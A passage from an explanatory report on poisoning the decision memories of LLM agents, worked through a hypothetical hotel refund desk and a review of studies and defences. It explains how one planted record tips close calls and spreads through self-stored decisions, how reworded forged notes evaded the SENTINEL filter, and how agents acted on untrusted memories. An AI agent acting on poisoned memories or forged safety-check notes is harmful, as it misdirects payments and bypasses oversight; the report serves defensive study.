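These were classification tasks, such as sorting customers' questions by topic, where each text has one correct label and the model has no written policy to weigh against the examples. The planted-copy result also comes from exploratory work on one model. The effect might be smaller or larger at a refund desk.

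Two other studies support the idea that a single record can matter, although neither used a store of past decisions. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested small models that guard restricted information. A single correct decision earlier in the same session made 13 models more likely to break the restriction on the next request. In the worst case the rate of safe decisions fell by nearly half.

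Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents five or six memories about a user's personal habits, such as always choosing the cheapest option, and then an unrelated professional task. The habits affected the settings the agents chose. When the researchers varied the share of biased memories, a small fraction produced nearly the full effect. They had searched for scenarios where this would happen, so the result shows that it is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

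### When the stored score belongs to the same case

Sometimes the nearest record is an earlier decision on the same case, such as when a customer appeals or resubmits a claim. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier score pulls a new one toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. They asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The models saw the text alone, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose the previous score at random, always below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

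Across 192,000 attempted calls, seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the made-up score and its notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22.3 percentage points for Claude and 14.4 for GPT-4.1.

The size of the false score sometimes made little difference. In one test on a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave about the same mark whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. In another test, on a summary, a higher previous score led to a higher mark. Under the refund desk's formula, a planted 95 always has more effect than a planted 60, but this may not hold for a real model.

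Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks whether marketing messages follow the rules. An older classifier had judged 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. For the other 219, which the classifier had judged correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 an invented wrong label. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without the label, it switched to the false answer in 17.

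Warning the model to disregard earlier judgments removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages, but it did not reduce the shift on the one scoring task where the researchers tried it. Asking the model to reason step by step made that shift larger.

All the false scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment measured only a downward effect. The version with the false score also contained an attempt number, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The models are older than those in Yao and colleagues' study. Still, an operator who wants appeals to be reviewed independently should keep the first verdict out of the prompt.

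### The first poisoned score

The refund desk can now process the hot-water request with the planted record in its memory. The search returns scores of 95, 30 and 20 instead of 30, 20 and 25. Their mean is 48.3, and the model's policy reading is still 55, so

$$\text{score}=\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 55+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{95+30+20}{3}=27.5+24.2=51.7$$

The clean score was 40, so the desk would have refused the refund. Instead, it pays the refund and stores the 51.7 score as a new precedent, which can influence later claims.

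If a planted record with score m displaces an honest one with score h, the new score rises by

$$\Delta=\frac{m-h}{2k}$$

Here that is (95 − 25)/6, or 11.7 points. A recorded outcome of 85 would have been enough for the attacker, bringing the request to exactly 50, so a check that flags only extreme scores could miss such a record.

The formula also shows why a single planted record can change only close decisions. With these records, it can change the decision only if the clean score is between 38.3 and 50. A claim with a clean score of 20 would rise to 31.7, and the desk would still refuse it. With more planted records, claims with lower clean scores could also be paid. If all three retrieved records had scores of 95, the desk would pay any claim with a policy reading of 5 or more.

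Retrieving more records reduces the weight of each. With ten records, nine of them honest and averaging 25, the planted 95 would raise the score by 3.5 points, and the desk would refuse the claim. But a larger k also lowers the similarity a record needs to be retrieved, which helped the attack in the tests by Sunil and colleagues. Wang and colleagues planted five records and found that some simpler attacks succeeded most often when k was about five, and less often once the extra records were honest. Their own attack succeeded at every k they tried. Increasing k therefore helps only if there are enough similar honest records to fill the additional places.

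Evidence from real models mostly indicates that uncertain cases are easier to move. When Bodner gave plausible wrong labels to 30% of the examples in the pool, Jev's accuracy fell by 15.5 points on texts where it had been moderately confident without examples, but by only 5.3 points where it had been more than 80% confident. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models yes-or-no questions after a conversation containing mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The effect was small, about five percentage points on average, but roughly twice as large for items on which the model's answers had varied beforehand. Past "no" verdicts also had about 1.5 times the effect of past "yes" verdicts, so a false refusal might do more damage than a false approval.

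When Yao and colleagues retested their 65 requests without past cases, only 24 were still close calls by their original standard. The effect of the past cases' outcomes was 35.1 points for those 24 and 41.5 for the rest, with widely overlapping intervals. All 65 had looked like close calls at first, so the study doesn't show what would happen to a request that the policy clearly settles. Bodner's results suggest that even confident decisions can fail if most of the evidence is false. With three wrong labels, Jev lost 41.4 points on texts where it had been more than 80% confident.

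An attacker who understands the policy can also describe a claim so that its score falls near the threshold, where one planted record is enough to change the decision.

### Measuring the effect on a live system

Published results can't tell an operator how much one record matters in a particular system, because the effect depends on the model, the prompt and the store. Yao and colleagues propose an audit that an operator can run with its own policy and records. It consists of selecting close calls, writing near-copies, changing one part at a time, and repeating the test with normal retrieval. A version for the refund desk, with a test of single records added, might look like this:

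1. Take a sample of recent requests and score each one several times with the memory switched off. Keep those that the desk approves between 25% and 75% of the time, and add some clear-cut requests for comparison.
2. Turn retrieval on and score each request with its normal records. Then change the recorded outcome of the nearest record only, and score the request again.
3. Change the outcomes of all the retrieved records together, in both directions.
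4. Hide the outcomes but leave the facts, then remove the records altogether. The difference shows what the facts do on their own.
5. In a copy of the store, flip a share of the recorded outcomes and let the search run normally.

In the second, third and fourth steps, the operator should make the changes after retrieval, in the text that goes to the model. This leaves the live database untouched and keeps an old copy of a score in the index from affecting the test. The operator also has to stop the system from saving the test verdicts, or they would become precedents themselves.

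Yao and colleagues' past cases had facts and a decision but no reason. A record at the refund desk might also include a reason. If the test changes the score to 95 but keeps a reason that explains why the claim was weak, the model could detect the contradiction. An attacker would write a reason that matches the score. The operator should therefore run the test once with the reasons removed and once with reasons that fit the changed outcomes.

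For a system that produces scores, the most useful result is the change in the new score divided by the change in the recorded outcome. At the refund desk, changing a record from 25 to 95 moves the new score by 11.7, so the ratio is 11.7/70, or about one sixth. The operator can multiply this ratio by the largest change an attacker could plausibly make to a record, which gives the resulting shift in score, and then count the recent decisions that scored within that distance of the threshold. One bad record could have changed any of these decisions. Real models may not respond in proportion, so it's worth testing several recorded values, including some just above the threshold.

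A small audit will find only large effects. Yao and colleagues made 390 decisions for each combination of facts and outcomes, and the interval around their main result still extended about ten points on either side. Running the same request fifty times measures the effect on that request precisely but gives little information about others, so it is better to add more requests than more repetitions. The operator should also repeat the audit whenever the model changes. The effect of the recorded outcomes, averaged over both sets of near-copies, was 33.7 points lower in Claude Opus 5.5 than in Claude Haiku 5.5, so switching to a cheaper model in the same family could make a resistant desk vulnerable.

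## How the error is copied into later decisions

The refund desk has now paid a claim it should have refused, and it saves that decision like any other. The new record, D1, has a score of 51.7 and a reason that the desk's own model wrote. A check of D1's origin would find nothing wrong, because the claim came in through the normal form and nobody edited the database. When a similar request arrives, the search can return both D1 and the planted record, so that two records support the same error.

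### Three more requests at the refund desk

From here on, P means the planted record, not the policy reading in the scoring formula, which stays at 55 for every request in this example. Suppose more hot-water claims arrive, all worded so similarly that each new decision ranks above the older honest records. After the third request, an employee finds and deletes P.

| Request | Records retrieved | Score | Score if P had never existed |
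|---|---|---|---|
| First | P (95), 30, 20 | 51.7, stored as D1 | 40.0 |
| Second | P (95), D1 (51.7), 30 | 56.9, stored as D2 | 42.5 |
| Third | P (95), D1 (51.7), D2 (56.9) | 61.4, stored as D3 | 46.3 |
| Fourth, after the deletion of P | D1 (51.7), D2 (56.9), D3 (61.4) | 55.8 | 49.0 |

For the second request, the calculation is 27.5 + (95 + 51.7 + 30)/6, or 56.9. By the third, the desk no longer retrieves any honest precedent. Deleting P lowers the next score, but the desk still pays, because P's three descendants now fill all the places. If the desk goes on retrieving its three latest decisions, the score settles at 55, which is the model's own policy reading. The memory then only repeats that reading and adds no independent information, since the old refusals that used to lower the score are no longer retrieved.

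Some of this drift would happen without the attack, as the last column shows. Without P, the desk refuses all four requests, but each refusal is a little milder than the last and displaces a stricter one. If the desk kept retrieving its three latest decisions, the fifth request would score 50.5 and the desk would pay. Even without an attack, a system that stores its own decisions as precedents can lose the original ones this way. P made the desk start paying four requests earlier and pushed the scores higher.

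### When the taint grows

Whether the error spreads or dies out depends on how many new tainted records each existing one produces. A simple estimate is

$$R=\text{later cases that retrieve a tainted record}\times\text{chance that each is tipped}\times\text{share stored}$$

where "tipped" means that the tainted record changed the verdict. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the condition. If five later cases retrieve each tainted record, 30% of them are tipped and the system stores 80% of its decisions, then R = 5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.2. Each tainted record produces 1.2 more on average, so the taint grows. After ten rounds of copying, the expected total is about 32 records.

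If the system stores only half of its decisions, R falls to 0.75 and the taint dies out. The expected total, including the original, is

$$1+0.75+0.75^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.75}=4$$

These are averages, so the line of copies from a single poisoned record can still die out. If the number of copies per record varies randomly around 1.2 (following a Poisson distribution), this happens about 69% of the time. With five separately planted records, all five lines die out only about 15% of the time.

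An operator can use R to see which factor would be easiest to reduce, but not to forecast the number of bad decisions. The formula would count D3 three times, because D3 had three tainted records in view. The chance of tipping a case isn't fixed, since several tainted records together can tip claims that P alone could not. The formula also ignores requests that the desk still refuses, which may go into the store with raised scores. Growth must eventually stop, because the number of customers who complain about hot water is limited.

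In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) analyse a similar cycle, in which an agent derives rules from its past runs, follows them in new runs, and derives more rules from those. They split the chance of storing another bad rule into three parts: the chance that the new rule draws on runs in which the agent was shown a bad rule, the chance that the new rule is also bad, and the chance that the system keeps it. The product of the three is much like R, but it covers only one step. They warn that it does not show that errors build up over time, because each part can change as the store changes. The same limitation applies to R.

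### Evidence that agents copy their own records

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents that store their past work. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies types of network attack. The more closely a new task resembled a past task the agent retrieved, the more closely the agent's new output resembled the stored one. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but it also leads the agent to repeat any errors in that output.

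They then ran each agent through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks under four rules for what to store. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
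| Work that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. To check that stored errors were responsible, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. The agent improved at once, and under the rules that stored everything or only what a language model approved, its lead over the normal version kept growing as it worked through more tasks.

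The errors in these tests were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, and most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The last row also depends on knowing the right answer, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. A refund desk that stores every decision and rarely learns which ones were right is closest to the second row.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added malicious text to one tool result during an agent's first task, let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, and tracked the text through five memory systems. It distinguished entries written during the first task from copies, which are later entries that also contained the malicious text. The benchmark does not save retrieved memories again, so a copy appeared only if something the agent said, did or read in a later task included the text and was recorded in a new entry.

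The table covers 93 task sequences with GPT-5.6 Luna. In each cell, the first number is for plain malicious text and the second is for text that another model refined against that memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Poisoned retrievals that included a copy |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0%, 44.0% | 39.7%, 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 7.8%, 9.3% | 18.2%, 37.3% |
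| Letta | 15.3%, 46.3% | 22.7%, 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 7.9%, 21.0% | 21.9%, 46.1% |
| Memora | 20.4%, 29.8% | 37.7%, 52.3% |

Deleting the original entries would still have left a copy among the retrieved entries in every case counted in the last column. Copying was therefore common, but for the plain text the original entry was the main source of poisoned retrievals. Retrievals that contained only copies made up less than 10% of the total in every system. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries together may make a malicious instruction look like an established precedent, although they did not test this separately. The poison in these tests was an instruction, so a false refund score might spread more easily or less easily.

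### A precedent from predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop in software that sends police to the areas where they have recorded the most crime. In the model, an urn contains red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day the software draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

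If both areas have the same crime rate, the software does not converge on an equal split. The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. An urn that starts with one of each is equally likely to end up with any split. Adding one red ball to that urn at the start raises the expected long-run share of red from one half to two thirds. If the urn already holds a hundred of each, one extra ball barely changes the expected share. This fits the earlier finding that poisoned records have the most effect where there are few honest ones, and suggests that an early false record does more damage than a late one.

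Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the outcome more extreme. With rates of 10% and 11%, the software ends up sending the officer to the second area practically every time. Ensign and colleagues then added crimes that residents report themselves, which enter the data wherever the officer is. At these rates, the first area should get 47.6% of the visits. Their formula gives it 37.6% if residents' reports have a tenth of the weight in the data, and 46.4% if they have half.

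The important difference between the urn and the refund desk is that the urn's balls determine only where the officer looks, while a stored score also directly affects the next verdict. But both systems learn from data that their own decisions produced, and a modest amount of outside information helps both a lot. For the desk, that information would be some claims whose outcomes come from an investigation or from an employee who hasn't seen the precedents.

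### How summaries hide where a claim came from

Consolidation can make a bad record harder to question. Suppose the desk runs a nightly job that turns similar cases into guidance, and the job receives P, D1, D2 and D3. It might write that guests who run out of hot water usually get a refund. This makes one planted claim look like a consistent practice, and a model or employee who reads the guidance can't see that one of the four cases behind it was false and that the other three depended on it.

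In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how summaries treat uncertain claims. He gave memory products a casual remark that an employee, Alice, had become an administrator, though she had only viewing rights. Mem0 and LangMem turned the remark into a statement of fact for all five wordings he tried. A store that kept the original text never did so.

Kwon then put different versions of the false claim directly into the prompts of five models that decided on access requests. When the claim was stated flatly, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Attributing it to a user made almost no difference for four of the models but lowered the rate to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A forged reference to the "system of record" left the rate at 81%. Saying that Alice was "probably" an administrator lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%. In a second test, a model checked expenses against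 an inflated budget figure and wrongly approved 38% of them, whether the figure had no source, a named source or a forged one.

The models seemed to be influenced by how certain the claim sounded and mostly not by who had made it. The tests were small, used constructed scenarios and were run on models that are no longer current, so the percentages don't estimate a general rate.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. In one the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that should not have been enough to act on, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested both versions with seven ways of writing memories, most of them modelled on existing products, and seven language models.

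In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored at least some of the weakly sourced claims as if the user had made them. The remaining combination stored none of those claims. On average, the systems dropped 74.0% of the weakly sourced claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact and stored 17.8% with more authority than they deserved. About two in three of the stored claims therefore lost their limits.

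The researchers next removed the source from memories and gave models a task that depended on them. The models took the action in 50.3% of the cases where they shouldn't have and 49.4% of those where they should have, so they could no longer tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the text of the memory lowered the 50.3% figure only to 40.5%, which roughly agrees with Kwon. A separate label stating what the memory could authorise lowered it to 5.8%. Models can therefore use information about a source if they receive it in a clear enough form, but summarising may already have removed it.

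*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sources disappeared even more often. On cases adapted from a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's own history or workflow. The researchers used small, older models and a prompt that did not ask them to keep track of sources. Memories without their sources did not always cause harm, either. With the largest Qwen model used to write memories, 49.0% of the attacks on these cases led to the forbidden action.

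A lost correction has a similar effect. Kwon built conversations in which Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role. If the same conversation mentioned the change, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their memory, and the model granted none of the requests it should have refused. If it didn't, they kept the old fact, and the model granted 69% of those requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) similarly argues that when memory loses the record that a permission was revoked, the permission stays in effect. At the refund desk, an employee might reverse D1 in the database while last night's summary still counts it as an approval.

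### Bad guidance from honest records

A summary can mislead even if every record that went into it is true. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built 1,016 test cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version, and ran them on six models. Three of their five kinds of poisoning use only authentic experiences. The table shows how often each kind changed a model's choice on multiple-choice questions.

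| What the attacker changes | What this could mean at the refund desk | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the contexts from which the experiences come | The cases all involve listings that promised unlimited hot water, but the guidance covers every listing | 46.9% to 71.3% |
| Selection: which experiences the system keeps | The nightly job keeps the approvals and drops the refusals | 52.4% to 84.3% |
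| Path: the order in which the system merges them | The same cases arrive in an order that favours approval | 37.1% to 95.1% |

These rates cover only questions that a model had answered correctly both with no memory and with the clean memory. They show how easily such changes can alter behaviour, not how often an attacker could make them. Pan and colleagues controlled the selection and order directly, while a real attacker would have to influence them through the number and timing of claims.

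Follow-up tests support the explanation. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered correctly 96.2% of the time with access to all the experiences, compared with 28.8% with only the selected ones. When the researchers merged the same experiences in random order, it was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% in the attacker's order. Even in random order, it got more than a fifth of these questions wrong, so order alone can cause errors without an attacker.

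Repeated summarising can also do damage by itself. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which agents repeatedly condensed sound experiences into a text memory. Their performance sometimes improved briefly and then declined, in some cases below that of the same agent with no memory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared agents that stored the rules they derived with agents that used each rule once and discarded it. On simulated household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the rules and 26.7% when it kept them. The gap was smaller for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded 96.0% of the time when it discarded the rules and 92.7% when it kept them.

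### What limits the loop

Human review works by keeping tipped decisions out of the store. In the illustration with R = 1.2, reviewers who catch and correct more than one in six of them bring R below 1. Many desks would send close calls to a person, for example any score between 45 and 55. That rule would catch D1 at 51.7 but miss D2 at 56.9 and D3 at 61.4, because each round of copying makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Reviewing a random sample of approvals would avoid this problem. The reviewer should also judge the claim before looking at the precedents, since a person who reads P and D1 first may agree with them.

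Newer honest records can displace tainted ones from the retrieved set, but only if they were made independently of the tainted ones. A new decision by the desk is likely to be another descendant of the tainted records. Suppose an employee who hasn't seen the precedents refuses two similar claims and scores them both 20. If the next request retrieves these two and P, it scores exactly 50 and the desk still pays. With D1 in place of P, it scores 42.8 and the desk refuses.

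The benchmarks show a similar partial effect. Yang and colleagues gave their agents about 50 sessions of harmless history before the tasks began. With this history, the agents carried out the attack in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, a lower rate than without it for every memory system. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *MemPoison*, increased the number of background records from 50 to 500. The corruption rate fell by 11 to 25 percentage points but remained between 39% and 44%. Only about a tenth of the background records came from the same domain as the attack, so most of them probably offered little competition in the search.

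An expiry date reduces the number of later cases that can retrieve a record. If it halves that number in the illustration, R falls from 1.2 to 0.6. But each descendant gets its own expiry date, so the error can persist indefinitely after P expires if R stays above 1. Expiry also removes old legitimate precedents, which may be the only ones the attack hasn't affected.

Deleting rarely used records is not a reliable way to remove poisoned ones, because the system retrieves a successful poisoned record often. Xiong and colleagues tested such a rule, and in most of their tests it greatly shrank the store while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. They also tried deleting records that had led to poor results. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when a reliable judge assessed the results, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model did.

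The loop also weakens if recorded outcomes have little effect on the model's decisions, as seemed to be the case for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in the approval experiments by Yao and colleagues. For such a model, the chance of tipping a case may be close to zero, and R would then be close to zero too. But P stays in the store, so switching models later could start the copying long after anyone would think to look for an attack.

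## Controlling what is stored and what a stored record may do

The refund desk can defend its decision memory when it writes a record, when it retrieves records for a new request, or when it acts on the resulting score. Filters on new records are the easiest of these defences to install, but also the easiest for a false refund case like P to get past.

### Screening new records

A content screen reads each new entry and rejects anything that looks malicious. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested the screen in Aegis, a memory product from his own company. It checks the format of an entry, searches for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for known injection phrases, and asks a language model to classify doubtful text. In its best configuration it caught 83.2% of the attacks in a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. It also wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences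 containing words typical of attacks. (The paper's abstract gives 1.5%, which is the rate without the language model.)

He then took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, and added three false memories for each. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists and the false memories put the number at 15. The screen rejected none of the 360 false memories. They made up only 1.2% of the store, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

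Like a false refund case, these memories contained no instruction for a filter to detect. To reject the playlist memory, the filter would need the user's actual number of playlists, and a system that already had that number wouldn't need the memory. Karunanidhi tested only one filter, but the argument applies to any filter that checks only the text. The desk can do better by comparing a record with other data, for example by checking that the booking exists and that the guest stayed there.

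Asking a model how much to trust each entry does not solve the problem. Sunil and colleagues combined a model's assessment with several automatic checks to give each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini, their system rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates with the maximum score, and 54 of those were poisoned. A second filter that removed low-trust entries at retrieval would have kept all 54.

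A screen that does well in a test can also fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, studied forged notes that make an agent believe it has already completed a safety check. SENTINEL, a filter that looks for suspicious wording, stopped all 180 original attacks on GPT-4o. When the researchers reworded the notes, all 300 attempts succeeded, compared with 295 of 300 with no filter.

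Their own defence relies on a separate log rather than on the record's wording. Whenever the agent actually performs a safety check, trusted code writes the event to this log, which the attacker can't alter. The agent may skip a check only if the log contains a matching event. None of the reworded attacks succeeded against this rule on any of the three models tested. The rule works only for statements that correspond to a logged event, so the desk could use it to verify that an employee reviewed a claim, but not that the shower ran cold after ten minutes.

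### Ranking records by trust

The desk could instead store doubtful records and rank them lower in searches. Aegis does this by adding a trust term to the similarity score. Leaving out some smaller terms, the formula is

$$\text{rank score}=w_s\cdot\text{similarity}+w_t\cdot\text{trust}$$

The trust value depends on the channel through which a memory arrived. It is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content. An untrusted memory therefore outranks a trusted one whenever its lead in similarity is greater than

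$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With Aegis's default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. Karunanidhi's false memories repeated the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was, easily enough to overcome the trust bonus. Accuracy was 31.7% with the ranking and 30.0% without it, a difference that could well be due to chance.

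He then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%. But cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so once any trusted memory has a similarity of 0.5, no untrusted memory can outrank it. The new weights in effect banned untrusted content, which helped when that content was unimportant. When the correct answers arrived through an untrusted channel, however, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% without any attack.

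Karunanidhi concludes that the added trust term has no usable setting, because any weight that can resist an attacker who copies a question's wording will also exclude honest untrusted content. He measured only two settings, and a margin slightly above 0.32 might have worked better in his test. But his attacker did not try to maximise similarity, so a more careful one could probably exceed that margin too. He suggests limiting how many untrusted memories the prompt can include, but has not tested this.

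Trust ranking has a more basic problem at the refund desk, where customers supply the facts in nearly every record. A label based on the channel could therefore give P the same rank as an honest case. But the desk knows which recorded outcomes an employee confirmed and which the system produced by itself, so a trust label in a decision memory should describe how the desk established the outcome.

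### Limiting what a record can authorise

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes leaving untrusted records in the store but preventing them from causing payments or other consequential actions on their own. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a false bank account number for a supplier. The scheme works as follows:

1. When the agent saves the number, a monitor outside the language model records that it came from the web. The monitor goes by the channel and ignores anything the text says about its own origin. It marks the entry as unable to trigger an action.
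2. If the agent later summarises the entry, the summary inherits the mark. So does the output of a trusted tool that received the entry as input.
3. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor checks where the account number came from. It blocks a number with an untrusted origin unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact payment. More copies of the web page do not count as confirmation.

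Without a defence, attacks that disguised the origin of a memory succeeded in 68% of attempts across eight models, and direct attacks succeeded in 84%. With the scheme, none succeeded, and legitimate actions confirmed by two trusted sources still went ahead. When Louck removed the confirmation step in a related test, no attacks succeeded, but task success dropped from 96% to 77%.

Xu and colleagues use a similar principle in their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, or PPMF. Each memory has a trust level in a field that the language model can't edit. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A claim in a summary gets no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

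$$\text{authority(claim)}\le\min_i\,\text{authority(source}_i)$$

Before the agent uses a tool, PPMF matches details such as the recipient or web address to the memories they came from. If several memories match, it uses the lowest trust level among them. A memory at the external level is enough for reading information, but a purchase or a password change requires a user-confirmed memory. Even if a summary presented an instruction from a web page as the user's normal workflow, the instruction could not authorise a purchase. Adding "user-confirmed" to the text would not change this, because PPMF reads only the protected field.

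In a test based on 3,680 web pages, a prompt filter let 60.9% of the attacks through, while PPMF stopped them all and allowed every confirmed action. PPMF's result follows almost directly from the test's design, because PPMF checks for confirmations and the researchers attached them only to the harmless cases. The tests with damaged labels are more informative. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they marked 10% of actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% succeeded. Removing 20% of the origin labels let no attacks through, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went ahead.

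A decision memory is harder to protect in this way, because P never supplies the account number or the amount. It only raises the score from 40 to 51.7, and the money goes to the customer who asked for it, so a check on the origin of the account number would find nothing wrong. Louck acknowledges that untrusted memories can still bias answers that do not trigger an action. A biased score is close to that case, even though a payment follows.

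The desk could apply the same principle to the score by paying automatically only if a claim reaches 50 without any unconfirmed records. For the hot-water request, leaving out P brings back the honest record with a score of 25. If the three honest records are all confirmed, the claim's score returns to 40, and the desk sends the claim to an employee. The desk needs a second scoring run only when the first run retrieves unconfirmed records and would lead to a payment.

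### Visible labels and enforced rules

A model that can see that a memory is untrusted might decline to act on it, even without outside control. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested this with six current models in a simulated back-office job that included paying suppliers and sending reports. Each model encountered 150 planted items across the runs. One version had no defence. In another, the model saw a label giving each memory's origin. In the last, software also enforced the labels, so that an untrusted memory could not lead to an action unless the user confirmed it.

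The table shows, as percentages, how often planted items caused a wrong action and how often the models completed requests correctly without involving the user when no items were planted.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels only | Enforced | Completed without the user: no defence | Labels only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
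| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Labels alone were nearly enough to keep four of the models from using untrusted memories. When a request required an action and only untrusted memories were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them, but Llama did in 347 of 349 cases. An operator who relies on labels would therefore have to repeat the test every time the model changes.

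With enforcement, attacks succeeded only on Llama, and only when the simulated user approved a confirmation request. This user approved one in ten requests for a planted value. When Motwani raised the rate to one in two, 15.3% of attacks on Llama succeeded. Real employees who see many such requests may approve them without much thought, so the confirmation step needs its own tests.

The results without defenses also fit Karunanidhi's argument about plain falsehoods. The five models other than Llama saved something from 132 of 250 plainly worded planted documents, but from only 34 of 290 that contained blunt orders.

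These attacks were fixed templates, and Karunanidhi's false memories came from a single attempt and were not refined. Most tests of memory defences use attacks that, like these, do not adapt to the defence, and the SENTINEL results show how misleading such tests can be. Louck did test an attacker who knew the scheme and inserted forged confirmations into the text. The attack failed because the monitor doesn't use the text to determine trust. Rewording should not defeat Motwani's enforced rules either, but a more convincing lie might persuade a person to approve it.

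### What the defences cost without an attack

Enforcement reduced the share of requests completed without the user to 86% for every model. Motwani explains that the figure is the same because each test run included 15 legitimate details from outside, such as a supplier's new account number. The first request that needed each detail required a question or a confirmation, which affected 15 of the 105 requests counted, or 14%. The system then treated the detail as the user's own and didn't ask again.

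The amount of work therefore depends on how many new outside facts a system relies on. A refund desk receives new facts with every claim, so asking for confirmation of each one would take far too much work. Asking only when a claim would fail without an unconfirmed precedent would considerably reduce the number of requests.

Labels without enforcement caused more interruptions for the cautious models because the system merged the user's answer with older untrusted entries on the same subject and gave the result the lowest trust level. The model then retrieved an untrusted memory and repeated the question. In the enforced version, the system never merged trusted and untrusted entries. Motwani cites a more severe case from Zhan and colleagues, who found that giving each merged memory the most restrictive label of any source cut task success to about 5%. If the refund desk produces nightly guidance,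 it should summarise confirmed and unconfirmed records separately.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the cost of four simple defences on ordinary conversations that contained no attacks.

| Defence | Extra tokens used | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for known attack phrases | 0% | Nothing |
| Check on who supplied each message | 0% | Nothing |
| Language model that screens messages before storage | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 messages |
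| Language model that checks each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories |
| All four together | 4.5% | 9 messages and 1.3% of retrieved memories |

None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. The check on who supplied a message could not remove anything because the test conversations contained no information about origin. Its result is therefore no evidence that such checks preserve accuracy in practice.

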